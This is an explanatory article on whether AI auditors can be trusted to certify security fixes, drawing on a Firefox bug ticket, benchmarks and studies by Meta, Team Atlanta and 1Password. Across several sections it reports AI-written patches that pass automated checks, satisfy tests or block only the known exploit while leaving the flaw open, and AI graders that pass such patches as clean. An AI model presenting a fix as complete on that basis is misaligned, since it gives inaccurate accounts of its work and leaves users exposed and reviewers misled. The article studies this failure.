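# Can AI auditors be trusted to certify that security fixes work?

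## What an AI auditor certifies when it passes a security fix

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm. Developers remove it by changing the code, and this change is called a fix or a patch. Somebody then has to judge whether the fix works, because other people rely on that judgment when they ship the new version, install it and stop worrying about the old flaw. AI auditors, which are language models working alone or with tools, now do part of this judging. A certificate is a recorded statement that a named vulnerability is closed, on which others will rely. It can be a signed document, but it is far more often a word in a status field.

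It is easy to understand why people want machines to do this work. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 Firefox security fixes in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026, after it had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other models on the code.

### One vulnerability, from report to closed ticket

One example is a Firefox flaw from early 2026, whose full history is now public in Mozilla's bug ticket *Use-After-Free in StyleSheet::mAdopters with document or shadow root*. A researcher, writing with the help of AI, reported that Firefox kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who refilled that memory before Firefox used it again could make the browser write where it should not, and a web page could trigger this without any action by the user. The report included a proof of concept (PoC), an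 input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. In this case, it was a small web page that crashed the browser. A Mozilla engineer reproduced the crash, which confirmed that the flaw was real.

The crash happened in the code for stylesheets. Emilio Cobos Álvarez, the engineer who took on the ticket, traced it to a mistake in the layer that connects a page's scripts to the browser's internals. That mistake was the root cause, meaning the fault that makes a vulnerability possible, which may be far from where the program crashes. Cobos Álvarez wrote that Mozilla could "at least paper over this" in the stylesheet code, and offered to make either repair under this ticket and the other under a new one. A colleague was happy with either option. Mozilla added a one-line sanity check to the stylesheet code, and the root cause was fixed under a separate ticket.

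A security manager approved the one-line change, and developers merged it. A tester then reproduced the crash with the PoC on a build from 17 February, loaded the same page in newer builds, and saw no crash. When Mozilla added the fix to an older version that it still supports, the build broke because the older compiler did not recognize one marker in the new code. Mozilla removed the change until Cobos Álvarez had reworded it. The tester then repeated the test on two of the older versions, and the ticket's status became "VERIFIED FIXED". The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-4691.

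Those two words are the certificate, and they rest on a narrow test, which showed that a particular page no longer crashed Firefox. The researcher had pointed out that a page could reach the flaw through the whole document or through a "shadow root", a self-contained part of a page. The PoC used a shadow root. After looking at the patch, a Mozilla engineer put both routes under one ticket because a single piece of code appeared to serve both. The fix did not address the root cause. The people on the ticket knew this and were handling it separately, but someone who read only the status line would not know that.

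### Four claims inside "fixed"

What should the word cover? Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, asks three things of a fix: that it fully remove the vulnerability, that it introduce no other, and that it leave the program's functions alone. The demand for full removal hides a further split, between the attack that somebody has already shown and all the attacks that nobody has. So "fixed" can bundle four claims:

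1. The known attack now fails.
2. Nobody can reach the same flaw another way.
3. The program still does its job.
4. The fix has added no new vulnerability.

A toy example from Meta, which published a test set for AI-written fixes called AutoPatchBench in April 2025, shows how a fix can stop a known attack and still fail in other ways. A short function copies text into an eight-character space without checking the text's length, so longer text spills into neighbouring memory. Refusing only the exact text from the crash report would be an incomplete fix, because it would stop the known attack but any other long text would still trigger the same flaw. Deleting the copying altogether would stop every attack, but the function would no longer do anything useful. Meta's own repair copies at most seven characters and then adds a mark for the end of the text. Without that mark, the next step, which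 prints the text, may run on into the memory beyond it, which is a new vulnerability. Even with the mark, the repaired function silently cuts long text short. Whether it still does its job depends on what the program is for, which nobody can learn from the function alone.

Software vendors were releasing incomplete fixes well before AI wrote any. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) examined 24 flaws that attackers had exploited before the vendor had a fix, and found that 6 were closely related to flaws already public. Stone calls a patch correct if it no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, comprehensive if it applies that fix everywhere it is needed, and complete only if it is both. Stone observed that many vendors block only the path the PoC takes. After Microsoft patched an Internet Explorer flaw in 2019, the published PoC still worked.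 Microsoft patched it again that November, but by January 2020 attackers were using a slight variation.

One of the two basic ways an auditor can check a fix is to run the program, for example with the PoC or with tests. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a paper on automated vulnerability work, describes a careful version of this execution-based check: the PoC must succeed on the original program, fail once the patch is applied, and succeed again once the patch is removed. The last step guards against the attack having failed for an unrelated reason. Even so, the paper claims only that a passing patch blocked "the demonstrated behavior". Running the program gives the most direct evidence that the known attack fails. For the other claims, it can only sample possible inputs. More attack inputs may reveal another way to exploit the flaw, and ordinary tests may reveal a broken function, but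 a clean result covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

In a reading-based check, the auditor inspects the code without running it. A reader can, in principle, follow every path to the flaw, including paths for which no PoC exists, and can notice when a new line introduces a new vulnerability. Reading is therefore the natural way to look for incomplete fixes, but the reader may miss the problem. In January 2026, a web developer crashed Firefox by dragging a pop-up around a demonstration page. The cause was a dangerous way of handling a table in memory, in code that reviewers had recently passed. One engineer wrote in Mozilla's *Tab crashes when moving many elements that are anchor positioned* that they had known about this danger during the review, "but this escaped us at the time", perhaps because the structure of the code made it hard to see.

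Current products mix the two methods and differ in which claims they test. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes AI-written fixes that Google now offers to open-source projects. Google tests that each fix compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests, and for now its engineers also review each one. *Fix and verify security findings*, OpenAI's guide to its Codex Security tool, describes a "Verify fix" step that goes further by trying closely related ways to bypass the fix. The step does not separately search for new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI relies on the user to read the change beforehand and reject anything that weakens another security control. After a pass, the user still has to review the results and whatever remains unproven, then close the finding by hand.

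### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor can err by raising a false alarm, which is a verdict of "vulnerable" on sound code, or by giving false assurance, which is a verdict of "fixed" or "safe" on code that is still vulnerable.

A false alarm about a working fix leaves the ticket open, so somebody will look at the code again and has a fair chance of discovering the mistake, whereas false assurance about a broken fix removes the reason to look. False alarms still make developers recheck good work, delay the release, and leave users with the old flaw a little longer. If there are enough of them, people stop listening to the auditor.

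A fix may also show attackers where the flaw lies, which is why Mozilla asks on its approval form how easily someone could build an attack from the patch. Cobos Álvarez answered "not trivially", but acknowledged that the patch hinted at the root cause. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. If the fix does not work, that protection lasts only until Mozilla publishes the reports, which then give attackers instructions for exploiting a flaw that is still open.

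Something similar has happened without a language model. Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of partly random inputs until something crashes. The system behind it, ClusterFuzz, reruns each crashing input once a day. When the crash stops, ClusterFuzz comments that it has verified that the fix is correct, as Google's *Fixing a bug* explains, and it also closes the issue, according to Google's outline of the process. That comment is a stronger claim than the rerun supports. In *ARVO*, a collection of more than 6,100 reproducible vulnerabilities, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) traced one memory flaw that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed. The recorded fix had changed only a README file, which introduces a project to its users, and the real fix arrived nearly two years later. Until then, the tracker listed the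 flaw as fixed while giving attackers access to a working PoC.

### How many certificates are wrong

Someone who relies on a certificate wants to know how likely it is to be true. The auditor's skill alone does not settle that. Let *s* be the share of submitted fixes that are sound, *a* the share of sound fixes that the auditor passes, and *b* the share of bad fixes that it passes. Sound fixes with a pass then make up *s·a* of everything submitted, and bad fixes with a pass make up (1 − *s*)·*b*. The share of passed fixes that are sound is therefore

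*s·a* / (*s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*).

If, for illustration, *s* = 0.6, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.3, then 60 of every 100 fixes are sound and the auditor passes 57 of those. It also passes 12 of the 40 bad ones. It therefore issues 69 certificates, of which 57, or about 83%, are true, and nothing on the other 12 shows that they are wrong.

Real results can be much worse, even with a better check. Meta had security experts judge 44 fixes by Llama 4 Maverick, a model that is now old. All 44 had already passed a rerun of the original crash and ten minutes of fuzzing, but the experts accepted only 5. Meta then compared their verdicts with those of an automatic test, which checks whether the patched program behaves internally like one with the developers' real fix. The test passed all 5 sound fixes and 7 of the 39 bad ones, so *a* was 1 and *b* about 0.18. Both rates were better than the imaginary auditor's,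 but only 5 of the test's 12 passes were sound, because most of the fixes it received were bad. With the same error rates and a batch in which 60% of the fixes were sound, about 89% of its passes would have been right. The sample is small, but the arithmetic holds for any auditor: nobody can calculate how trustworthy its certificates are without knowing what share of the fixes it receives are sound.

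### Testing fix-writers and testing auditors

In Meta's experiment, a language model wrote the fixes, and only a testing tool and human experts judged them. Most published research also uses models to write fixes rather than to judge them. *PatchBench* (2026), for instance, tests whether coding agents can repair flaws whose real fix is in a different part of the code from the crash. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of a US government contest in automated security, reports that 38 to 46% of the fixes from two baseline agents passed every automatic check but turned out to be wrong when people read them.

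Studies like these help judge auditors only indirectly. They show what share of the fixes an auditor is likely to face are bad (1 − *s* in the formula) and what share of those bad fixes pass a given check (that check's *b*). If the fix-writer has already rerun the PoC and discarded every attempt that failed, an auditor that only reruns the same PoC will pass everything it receives.

A model's skill at writing fixes doesn't establish how well it judges them. To measure its judgment, researchers have to give it fixes they already know to be sound or unsound and count its correct and incorrect verdicts. In a report that Wheeler quotes, researchers at the security company 1Password argue that judging a patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one, but they were discussing human reviewers. A model that writes good fixes might still approve bad ones, and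 one that can't devise a fix might still find the flaw in someone else's, especially if it can run the program.

### Where opinions divide

People hold roughly three views on when to accept an AI auditor's certificate. Some would accept it if the auditor has rerun the attack against the patched program and seen it fail. Others want skilled people to decide, and would close nothing without human sign-off, meaning a named person's approval of the fix, given after or alongside the AI auditor's. A third group would put little weight on any opinion, human or machine, and would base the certificate on proofs or on fuller tests, such as the maintainers' tests, which a project's own developers added together with the real fix. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a failed attack shows that the flaw is gone, and whether a model can tell fixed code from vulnerable code by reading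 it. People also disagree about whether models are prone to deference, which means letting the author's standing, the wording of the task or an earlier report change a verdict that should depend on the code, and about whether human reviewers catch the bad fixes that an AI passes. Evidence can partly answer these questions, but it helps less in deciding who should sign the certificate and who is responsible when it is wrong.

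## The case for AI certificates backed by rerunning the attack

The case for accepting an AI auditor's certificate after the attack is rerun starts with a shortage of human time. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software that much of the world depends on. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, says that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic had also scanned open-source projects itself, and estimated that it had told their maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

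Anthropic said the count was low partly because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers ship fixes without announcing them. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. The gap has persisted. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed that its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many without that outside review, and had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight.

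Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step. In this step, people confirm that a flaw is real before anyone writes a fix, so these numbers show that skilled people are scarce, but not how long they need to check a fix. The numbers also don't show that the 629 fixes work, because "patched upstream" means only that a patch landed after the report, according to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

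OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that in the first three months or so after its Codex Security tool became available, human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system automatically judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. Each of these verdicts is a small certificate that a fix worked, and the system issued about seven for every one that a person issued. OpenAI did not explain how the system reached its verdicts or estimate how many were wrong.

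### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion

A language model can write a convincing explanation of a fix that doesn't work, and a reader may need hours to find the mistake. A rerun of the attack is easier to check. The proof-of-concept exploit either crashes the patched program or it doesn't, and anyone with both can repeat the test. Even if the model wrote both the fix and the report, the result doesn't depend on how confident it is.

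Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, call this kind of tool a "task verifier", a trusted way to confirm that an AI agent has achieved its goal. They think an agent that fixes vulnerabilities must at least verify that the vulnerability is gone and that the program still works as intended. At Anthropic, they built tools that tried to trigger the original bug again after each fix and separately ran the program's tests. They say this feedback "dramatically improves" the agent's output but give no figures.

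Anthropic also gave its views to the security company 1Password, which had studied fixes written by AI laboratories' models and then asked the laboratories to comment. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic believes that models now generate patches faster than anyone verifies them. It recommends basing verification on running the code instead of inspecting it, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities".

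Anthropic wants the evidence to come from running the program and an expert to make the decision, so its statement does not endorse certification by AI alone. Its qualification about current models leaves room to drop the expert later, but the statement sets no standard that a model would have to meet first.

### From crash to verdict

The usual checking procedure took shape in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built automated systems to find and fix flaws the organizers had planted in real open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*).

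The system first reproduces the failure by running the proof-of-concept attack on the unpatched program, in a sealed environment that contains everything the program needs, and confirming that the program crashes. Without this step, a later run with no crash doesn't show that the patch works, because the attack may never have worked in that environment. *The defender's window is closing* describes how OpenAI ran into this problem while securing its own systems. Its engineers had to sort out missing components and mismatched settings before they could tell whether a flaw had failed to reproduce or the test had been unable to run.

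Next the system applies the fix and rebuilds the program. If the program compiles, the system reruns the PoC and then the project's existing tests. If a step fails, the fix-writer usually receives the error message and tries again. Xu and colleagues counted a fix as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests. By that standard, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 flaws in Java programs, and the best system built specifically for patching repaired 13.

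Meta's AutoPatchBench, the test set behind the 44 fixes that security experts judged by hand, provides early evidence of how many fixes pass a check like this. Meta asked several models to repair 113 relatively simple crashes. For about 60% of the crashes, the models produced a fix that compiled and stopped the original input from crashing the program. Meta then tested those fixes with ten minutes of further fuzzing and an automatic comparison with the developers' real fix. Only 5 to 11% of the 113 crashes had a fix that passed both.

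The comparison runs both repaired programs on a varied set of inputs, pauses them at a matching point shortly after the repaired code finishes, and checks whether the values in memory agree. This is far more thorough than a rerun, but it has gaps. In some cases the PoC never reached the pause point, so there was nothing to compare. If both programs ran out of time, Meta counted them as equivalent. A larger obstacle for an auditor is that the method needs the developers' real fix, which doesn't yet exist when somebody has to certify a repair to a new flaw. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their low success rate is a poor guide to how well today's fix-writers perform. It does show how many bad fixes can pass a build and rerun when the fix-writer is weak.

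### Adding a second model

Some newer systems add a review by a model that did not write the fix. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, describe a detailed version. Before anyone changes the code, their system collects five kinds of evidence:

- **Reachability:** whether input that an attacker controls can travel to the dangerous operation, and by what path.
- **Reproduction:** a program that triggers the vulnerability.
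- **Oracle:** a test that defines what counts as vulnerable behaviour before the fix and safe behaviour after it.
- **Security boundary:** the inputs that the repaired program must block.
- **Preserved behaviour:** the legitimate uses that must continue to work.

Three agents gather this evidence without seeing one another's findings. A reviewing agent then checks that the findings describe the same flaw, partly by rerunning the reproduction and the oracle. Shi and colleagues give it two rules: agreement among agents does not count as evidence, and a claim with no support beyond the original vulnerability report stays unconfirmed. Both rules guard against several models repeating one mistake and appearing to corroborate each other.

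The system next turns the evidence into a table of test cases. Known attack inputs and their variants must fail, ordinary inputs must work as before, and the program must build. The table also includes unconfirmed claims, marked as unverified. The fix-writer runs every case, then a separate patch reviewer receives the diagnosis, the results and the code change, but not the fix-writer's reasoning, so a persuasive argument for a bad fix cannot sway it. The reviewer must also judge whether the change repairs the root cause, because the system wrote the table itself and passing it is not enough.

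Shi and colleagues tried this with three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, and compared it with two ordinary coding agents, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex, running the same models. On PatchEval's 230 repair tasks, their system solved 79% on average, against 72% for OpenCode and 70% for Codex. On SEC-bench's 300 tasks, it solved 93%, against 83% for OpenCode and 63% for Codex. A task counted as solved if the fix passed tests that the system had not seen.

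These are scores for fixes written by AI. They suggest that gathering and reviewing evidence helps produce better fixes, but they don't measure how often the patch reviewer approves a bad one. The system also showed no gain on flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Shi and colleagues say this is probably because their test environment had no network access, so the system could not watch such an attack happen.

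### How often a passing fix is right

The best evidence on how far a passing result can be trusted comes from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a study by researchers at Georgia Tech. It tested ten configurations of coding agents on 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. The configurations combined four agent programs with five models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts at fixing each crash. After every attempt, an automatic check applied the fix, compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input.

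The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand and cross-checked 456 of them. Even if a fix had passed every automatic check, they rejected it if it did not properly repair the vulnerability, introduced a new bug or unexpectedly changed what the program did. For comparison, they used an earlier result from *SoK*, in which Claude Code had worked on the same 63 crashes using the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

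| Configuration | Correct fixes, out of 63 | Share of passing fixes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 | about 62% |
| Lowest results among the ten, early 2026 | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best results among the ten, early 2026 | about 45 | about 80% |

The right-hand column shows that if an auditor had certified every fix that passed, about 20% of the certificates would have been false for the best configurations and about 40% for the worst. The checks stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, so the improvement came from the fixes. This strengthens the case for certificates backed by reruns, because the same rerun becomes more trustworthy as fix-writers improve, and the laboratories have released newer models since. But the worst result in 2026 was no better than the 2025 baseline on this measure, so an auditor cannot assume that a newer model's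 passing fixes are safe. Team Atlanta also ran each configuration only once, on planted flaws chosen for variety and not for difficulty.

Of the 145 fixes that passed the checks but failed the human review, 55 changed or broke the program's normal behaviour. Several agents, for instance, added a correct check but also made the function stop early and skip work it should have done. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom instead of the root cause, for example by enlarging a block of memory without correcting the miscalculation that caused the overrun. In 28 cases the safeguard was too weak or incomplete. Some fixes had more than one fault.

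How much these faults matter depends on what the certificate covers. All 145 fixes stopped the known attack, so a certificate limited to that claim would have been true every time. A fix that breaks a feature while closing the vulnerability is a bad fix, but it still protects users from the old flaw. The rerun is therefore somewhat better evidence of security than the 80% figure suggests. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other on four of the 145 cases.

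Team Atlanta then tried using a model as a judge. For each vulnerability, they gave GPT-5.3 Codex fixes from several agents, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. The only other guidance was that some of the fixes might be wrong. On the vulnerabilities where at least one passing fix was wrong, the model's choices beat every individual agent for almost every number of candidates from three to ten, and tied with the best agent for the rest. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result. The researchers think a sound fix is easier for the model to recognize when it can compare it with a clumsy or superficial one.

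This result is unusual because it is about AI judgment, but choosing among fixes is easier than certifying one. The model had to choose a fix even if every candidate was bad, whereas an auditor usually reviews a single fix and must be able to reject it.

### What the companies' products do now

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer tools that write security fixes, and all three tell customers that a person should approve the code. They differ more in how they confirm that a fix works.

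OpenAI describes the fullest check. The "Verify fix" step in Codex Security looks for bypasses, tests legitimate behaviour and checks whether the old bug has returned. If there is no PoC, it runs the strongest attack available. OpenAI also offers an automated mode that, in one run, scans a code change, then writes and verifies a fix for each finding. These patches still go through the customer's normal code review. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* likewise states that the tool proposes patches for human review and does not change code by itself.

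OpenAI has gone further with its own systems. During an internal security drive involving more than 250 people, its agents wrote all the fixes and tested them against running services, while people reviewed the consequential changes. OpenAI also began retesting fixes after deployment, and found that some merged patches were not yet running everywhere. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* lists this as a common failing: "A merged patch is treated as done." Rerunning the attack on a developer's copy cannot catch this problem, because the fix works there but is missing from machines that attackers can reach.

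OpenAI reports that it rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes from this drive. The low rate is good evidence that the fixes rarely caused serious disruption, but it doesn't show that they were complete, because nobody would have a reason to roll back an incomplete fix that broke nothing. The company also kept automatic ticket reopening turned off while it worked out how to account for deployment delays.

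In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described how its agent, CodeMender, used a language model to judge whether a changed function still did the same job, and corrected itself when the judge found a problem. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to an outside project. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, explain that the version Google now offers to businesses keeps the model judge. This version builds an attack and runs it in an isolated environment to prove that a flaw is real, then writes and tests a fix. *Now in preview* does not specify whether the tests include running the same attack again. Developers must review and approve each patch before it enters the code. Kilian and Ingram call Google's own review of its patches for open-source projects "a temporary measure", but the maintainers who receive the patches would still decide whether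 to use them.

Anthropic's product scrutinizes findings more closely than patches. Anthropic's *Claude Security* says that every finding passes "adversarial verification" before it reaches the customer's team, and that a person must review and approve every patch. The page describes no comparable test of the patch. It says Claude marks a finding as fixed once the fix ships, so that status would show only that the fix was delivered. A customer who wanted the execution-based evidence that Anthropic recommended to 1Password would need more than that status.

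### What supporters of this view concede

Even advocates of rerunning the attack treat a passed rerun as a minimum. Ben Asher and colleagues write that it increases their confidence in a patch but cannot guarantee that it is ready to merge, and they advise maintainers to examine AI-written fixes as closely as any from an outside contributor. If maintainers follow that advice, the rerun saves them from reading fixes that plainly fail, but they still have to read all the ones that pass. It therefore reduces the workload of overworked maintainers by less than the volume argument seems to imply.

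The method also needs an attack to rerun. In its internal drive, OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software. The rest included duplicates, false alarms and perhaps real flaws that were hard to set up for testing, so the figure does not mean that four-fifths of vulnerabilities can't be tested this way. But if nobody reproduced a real flaw before the fix, a clean result afterward is very weak evidence that the fix works, and the auditor has to rely on reading the code.

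A rerun also cannot rule out attacks that nobody has tried, though EviRepair's variants and OpenAI's bypass tests increase the number tested.

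## The case for leaving the verdict to skilled people

Some security researchers would let a model write a fix but want a person who knows the code to decide whether it works. Their main evidence comes from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), which 1Password published in August 2026 and revised on 26 October. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet said the name came from a colleague's remark that the patches looked like fixes but weren't.

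Mierczuk and colleagues found that the models often closed only some of the paths to a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. A hurried reviewer could easily accept either kind of patch. The researchers conclude that models need tight constraints and oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase. Without these, they think a highly automated system is more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix the flaws it is given.

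The Open Source Security Foundation's guide gives similar but milder advice. Wheeler tells developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write plenty of straightforward code but struggle with complex situations and local context. Many flaws need a change to only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and Wheeler thinks AI can be especially good at these once it knows what needs fixing. By this reasoning, experts should spend their time on the complex flaws. Wheeler relies on PatchBench as well as 1Password. In PatchBench, the best agent correctly repaired 59% of the 213 flaws, and no agent could repair 67 of them.

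Wheeler also relays a warning from 1Password's researchers that people who audit AI-written patches for complex flaws may spend most of their time rejecting bad code. If the researchers are also right that judging such a patch takes as much understanding as writing one, an expert who has to judge the patch might as well write it. That would be an argument against using AI both to write complex fixes and to certify them.

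### What 1Password tested

The researchers chose six serious flaws in open-source software, one each in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the Exim mail server, the messaging system ActiveMQ, Google's Gemini CLI coding tool, and Spring AI, which developers use to build AI features into Java programs. The Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the answers in training. The sample was deliberately difficult, because the real fix for each flaw changed several files, functions or code paths.

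The fixes came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each flaw and ran each prompt under three conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and free exploration. They ran every combination 20 times with each model, for 540 attempts per model on each flaw and 6,480 in all. They then removed 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080. By the time the results appeared, both companies had stronger models that 1Password had not tested, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*.

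1Password sorted the fixes into five classes:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 fixes |
|---|---|
| Closes the vulnerability and changes nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Closes the vulnerability but wrongly changes the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the vulnerability open | about 49.4% |
| Closes the vulnerability but adds a new one | about 2.4% |
| Leaves the vulnerability open and adds a new one | 2.1% |

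1Password now reports the last three classes as a single figure, 53.9%. The separate shares come from its August results. SANS, a security-training organisation, reported the 2.1%. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique by Davi Ottenheimer published by flyingpenguin, quoted a total of 4.5% for fixes that added a vulnerability. The other two shares follow by subtraction. Most of the failures were therefore fixes that left the flaw open without adding another.

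Only the first class, the "clean" fixes, would justify a certificate covering all four claims implied by the word "fixed". The second class includes fixes that rejected valid input along with malicious input, and fixes that replaced a list of what the program allows with a list of what it forbids. These closed the vulnerability, but a maintainer would have good reason to send them back.

Even among the fixes in the first two classes, more than a third were fragile: they blocked the route to dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, text from a user could reach a component that evaluates expressions (small pieces of code), so an attacker could make the program run commands. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the user's text before it reached this component. That may stop the input in the proof of concept, but another input may still get through. A correct fix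 replaces the component with a restricted version that cannot run dangerous expressions. On its summary page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, 1Password counted only 17% of all the fixes as robust.

A fragile fix may still be complete, with no other input that triggers the vulnerability. An auditor who tested many variants might find nothing and correctly certify the fix. But a later change elsewhere in the program could open a new route to the component, making the certificate out of date even though nobody had touched the fix. Tests of the current code can't cover that risk, but an engineer who knows how the project is likely to change can take it into account.

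According to 1Password, 31% of the fixes were clean when the models received carefully checked, correct guidance about the flaw and its repair, compared with only 15% when the guidance was wrong about the root cause or the direction of the fix. This supports the case for experts if an expert would have noticed the wrong guidance. The researchers believe that developers stand a good chance of noticing, but they based this on their own experience and did not measure it, as Ottenheimer objects on flyingpenguin.

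An attempt, including automatic validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a clean rate of 26%, four attempts would produce about one clean fix for around $10. Identifying the clean one is harder, and 1Password's costs do not include that work.

### The headline rests on AI auditors

Models also gave most of the verdicts behind these percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each graded their own fixes, starting afresh with a separate prompt, and then graded each other's. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades, partly because the models differed in how they judged their own work, and flagged disagreements for people to review. So the 26% mostly counts fixes that AI auditors passed, although the researchers argue that an expert should check AI's work.

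The graders had an advantage that an auditor of a newly discovered flaw would not have, because they could compare each fix with the developers' real one. The researchers checked a portion of the grades by hand, and Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm, drew attention to the results:

| Question | How often the models' grades matched the human reviewers' |
|---|---|
| Which of the five classes does the fix belong in? | 65.9% |
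| Has the fix closed the original flaw? | 87.7% |
| Has the fix introduced new bugs? | 70.5% |

The two models also disagreed on the class of 36.8% of the fixes. They were much better at judging whether the original flaw was gone than at judging what else the fix had done. These numbers measure AI verdicts directly, but they don't separate false assurance from false alarms, so they aren't enough to work out how many bad fixes the graders would have certified.

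The evidence is clearer for two of the six flaws, including Copy Fail. The Linux developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a limit wrong by one), which they corrected in their next change. The researchers used the uncorrected version as the graders' answer key. Of 783 AI-written fixes for this flaw, 248 repeated the error, but the graders caught it in only 24, as Ottenheimer recounts on flyingpenguin. The researchers found all 248 by comparing the rewritten code with the corrected fix, so this count does not depend on a model's judgment.

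The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, the same kind of memory mistake as the Firefox stylesheet flaw. About 40% of the fixes that used the right general design merely moved this mistake into a callback, a function that the program runs later. The graders passed many of these fixes as clean.

Both errors made the AI-written fixes look better than they were. But Trail of Bits also found that the graders mistook an intended change in behaviour for a fault in 8% of their verdicts on ActiveMQ fixes, which made those fixes look worse. The true clean rate could therefore be above or below 26%.

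These failures arguably support the case for experts better than the headline result does. The headline result is about how well two models write fixes, while the grading errors show that the same models missed serious faults even when given a reference fix. The failures also show a limit to what experts can guarantee, since the Linux kernel's own developers wrote the faulty answer key.

### How 26% and 86% can both be right

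Trail of Bits published a detailed rebuttal on 15 September and called the 26% figure misleading. The firm has a stake in the dispute because it runs Patch the Planet, a patching project with OpenAI, and 1Password's paper had criticized one of the project's patches.

The main objection is that the experiment did not resemble ordinary work. Two of the nine prompts, which produced 22% of the data, told the model to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the data, the model was not allowed to build or run the code. Both models ran at their default effort settings, and the researchers did not test whether more effort would have helped. The clean rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six flaws, so a different choice of flaws could easily have produced a very different average. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of that average at about nine percentage points.

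The firm then reanalysed the published data, keeping only the trials in which the model could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 fixes, or 86%, blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied.

The two percentages are based on different sets of fixes and different standards. The 26% is the share of all 6,080 fixes, including those written under bad instructions, that the graders thought closed every known path to the flaw without harming the program. The 86% is the share of about half of the fixes that stopped one known attack. Of the four claims, Trail of Bits measured the first, and 1Password tried to measure all of them.

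The difference in standards probably matters more than the bad instructions. 1Password's clean rate rises only from 26% to 31% when all the guidance the models receive is correct. The effect of forbidding tests is harder to judge, because Trail of Bits reports how many fixes in the trials it kept blocked the exploit, but not how many were clean.

A rough calculation still gives a lower limit for how many of the fixes that blocked the exploit fell short. About 1,580 fixes (26%) earned a clean grade. Even if all of these were among the 2,634 that blocked the exploit, the other 1,050 or so (40% of the 2,634) blocked it without earning a clean grade. An auditor that relied on rerunning the attack would have passed them all. The worst configurations in Team Atlanta's study had about the same share of wrong passes. The calculation doesn't show that 40% left users exposed, because some of these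 fixes closed the flaw but broke something else, and the grades themselves are unreliable.

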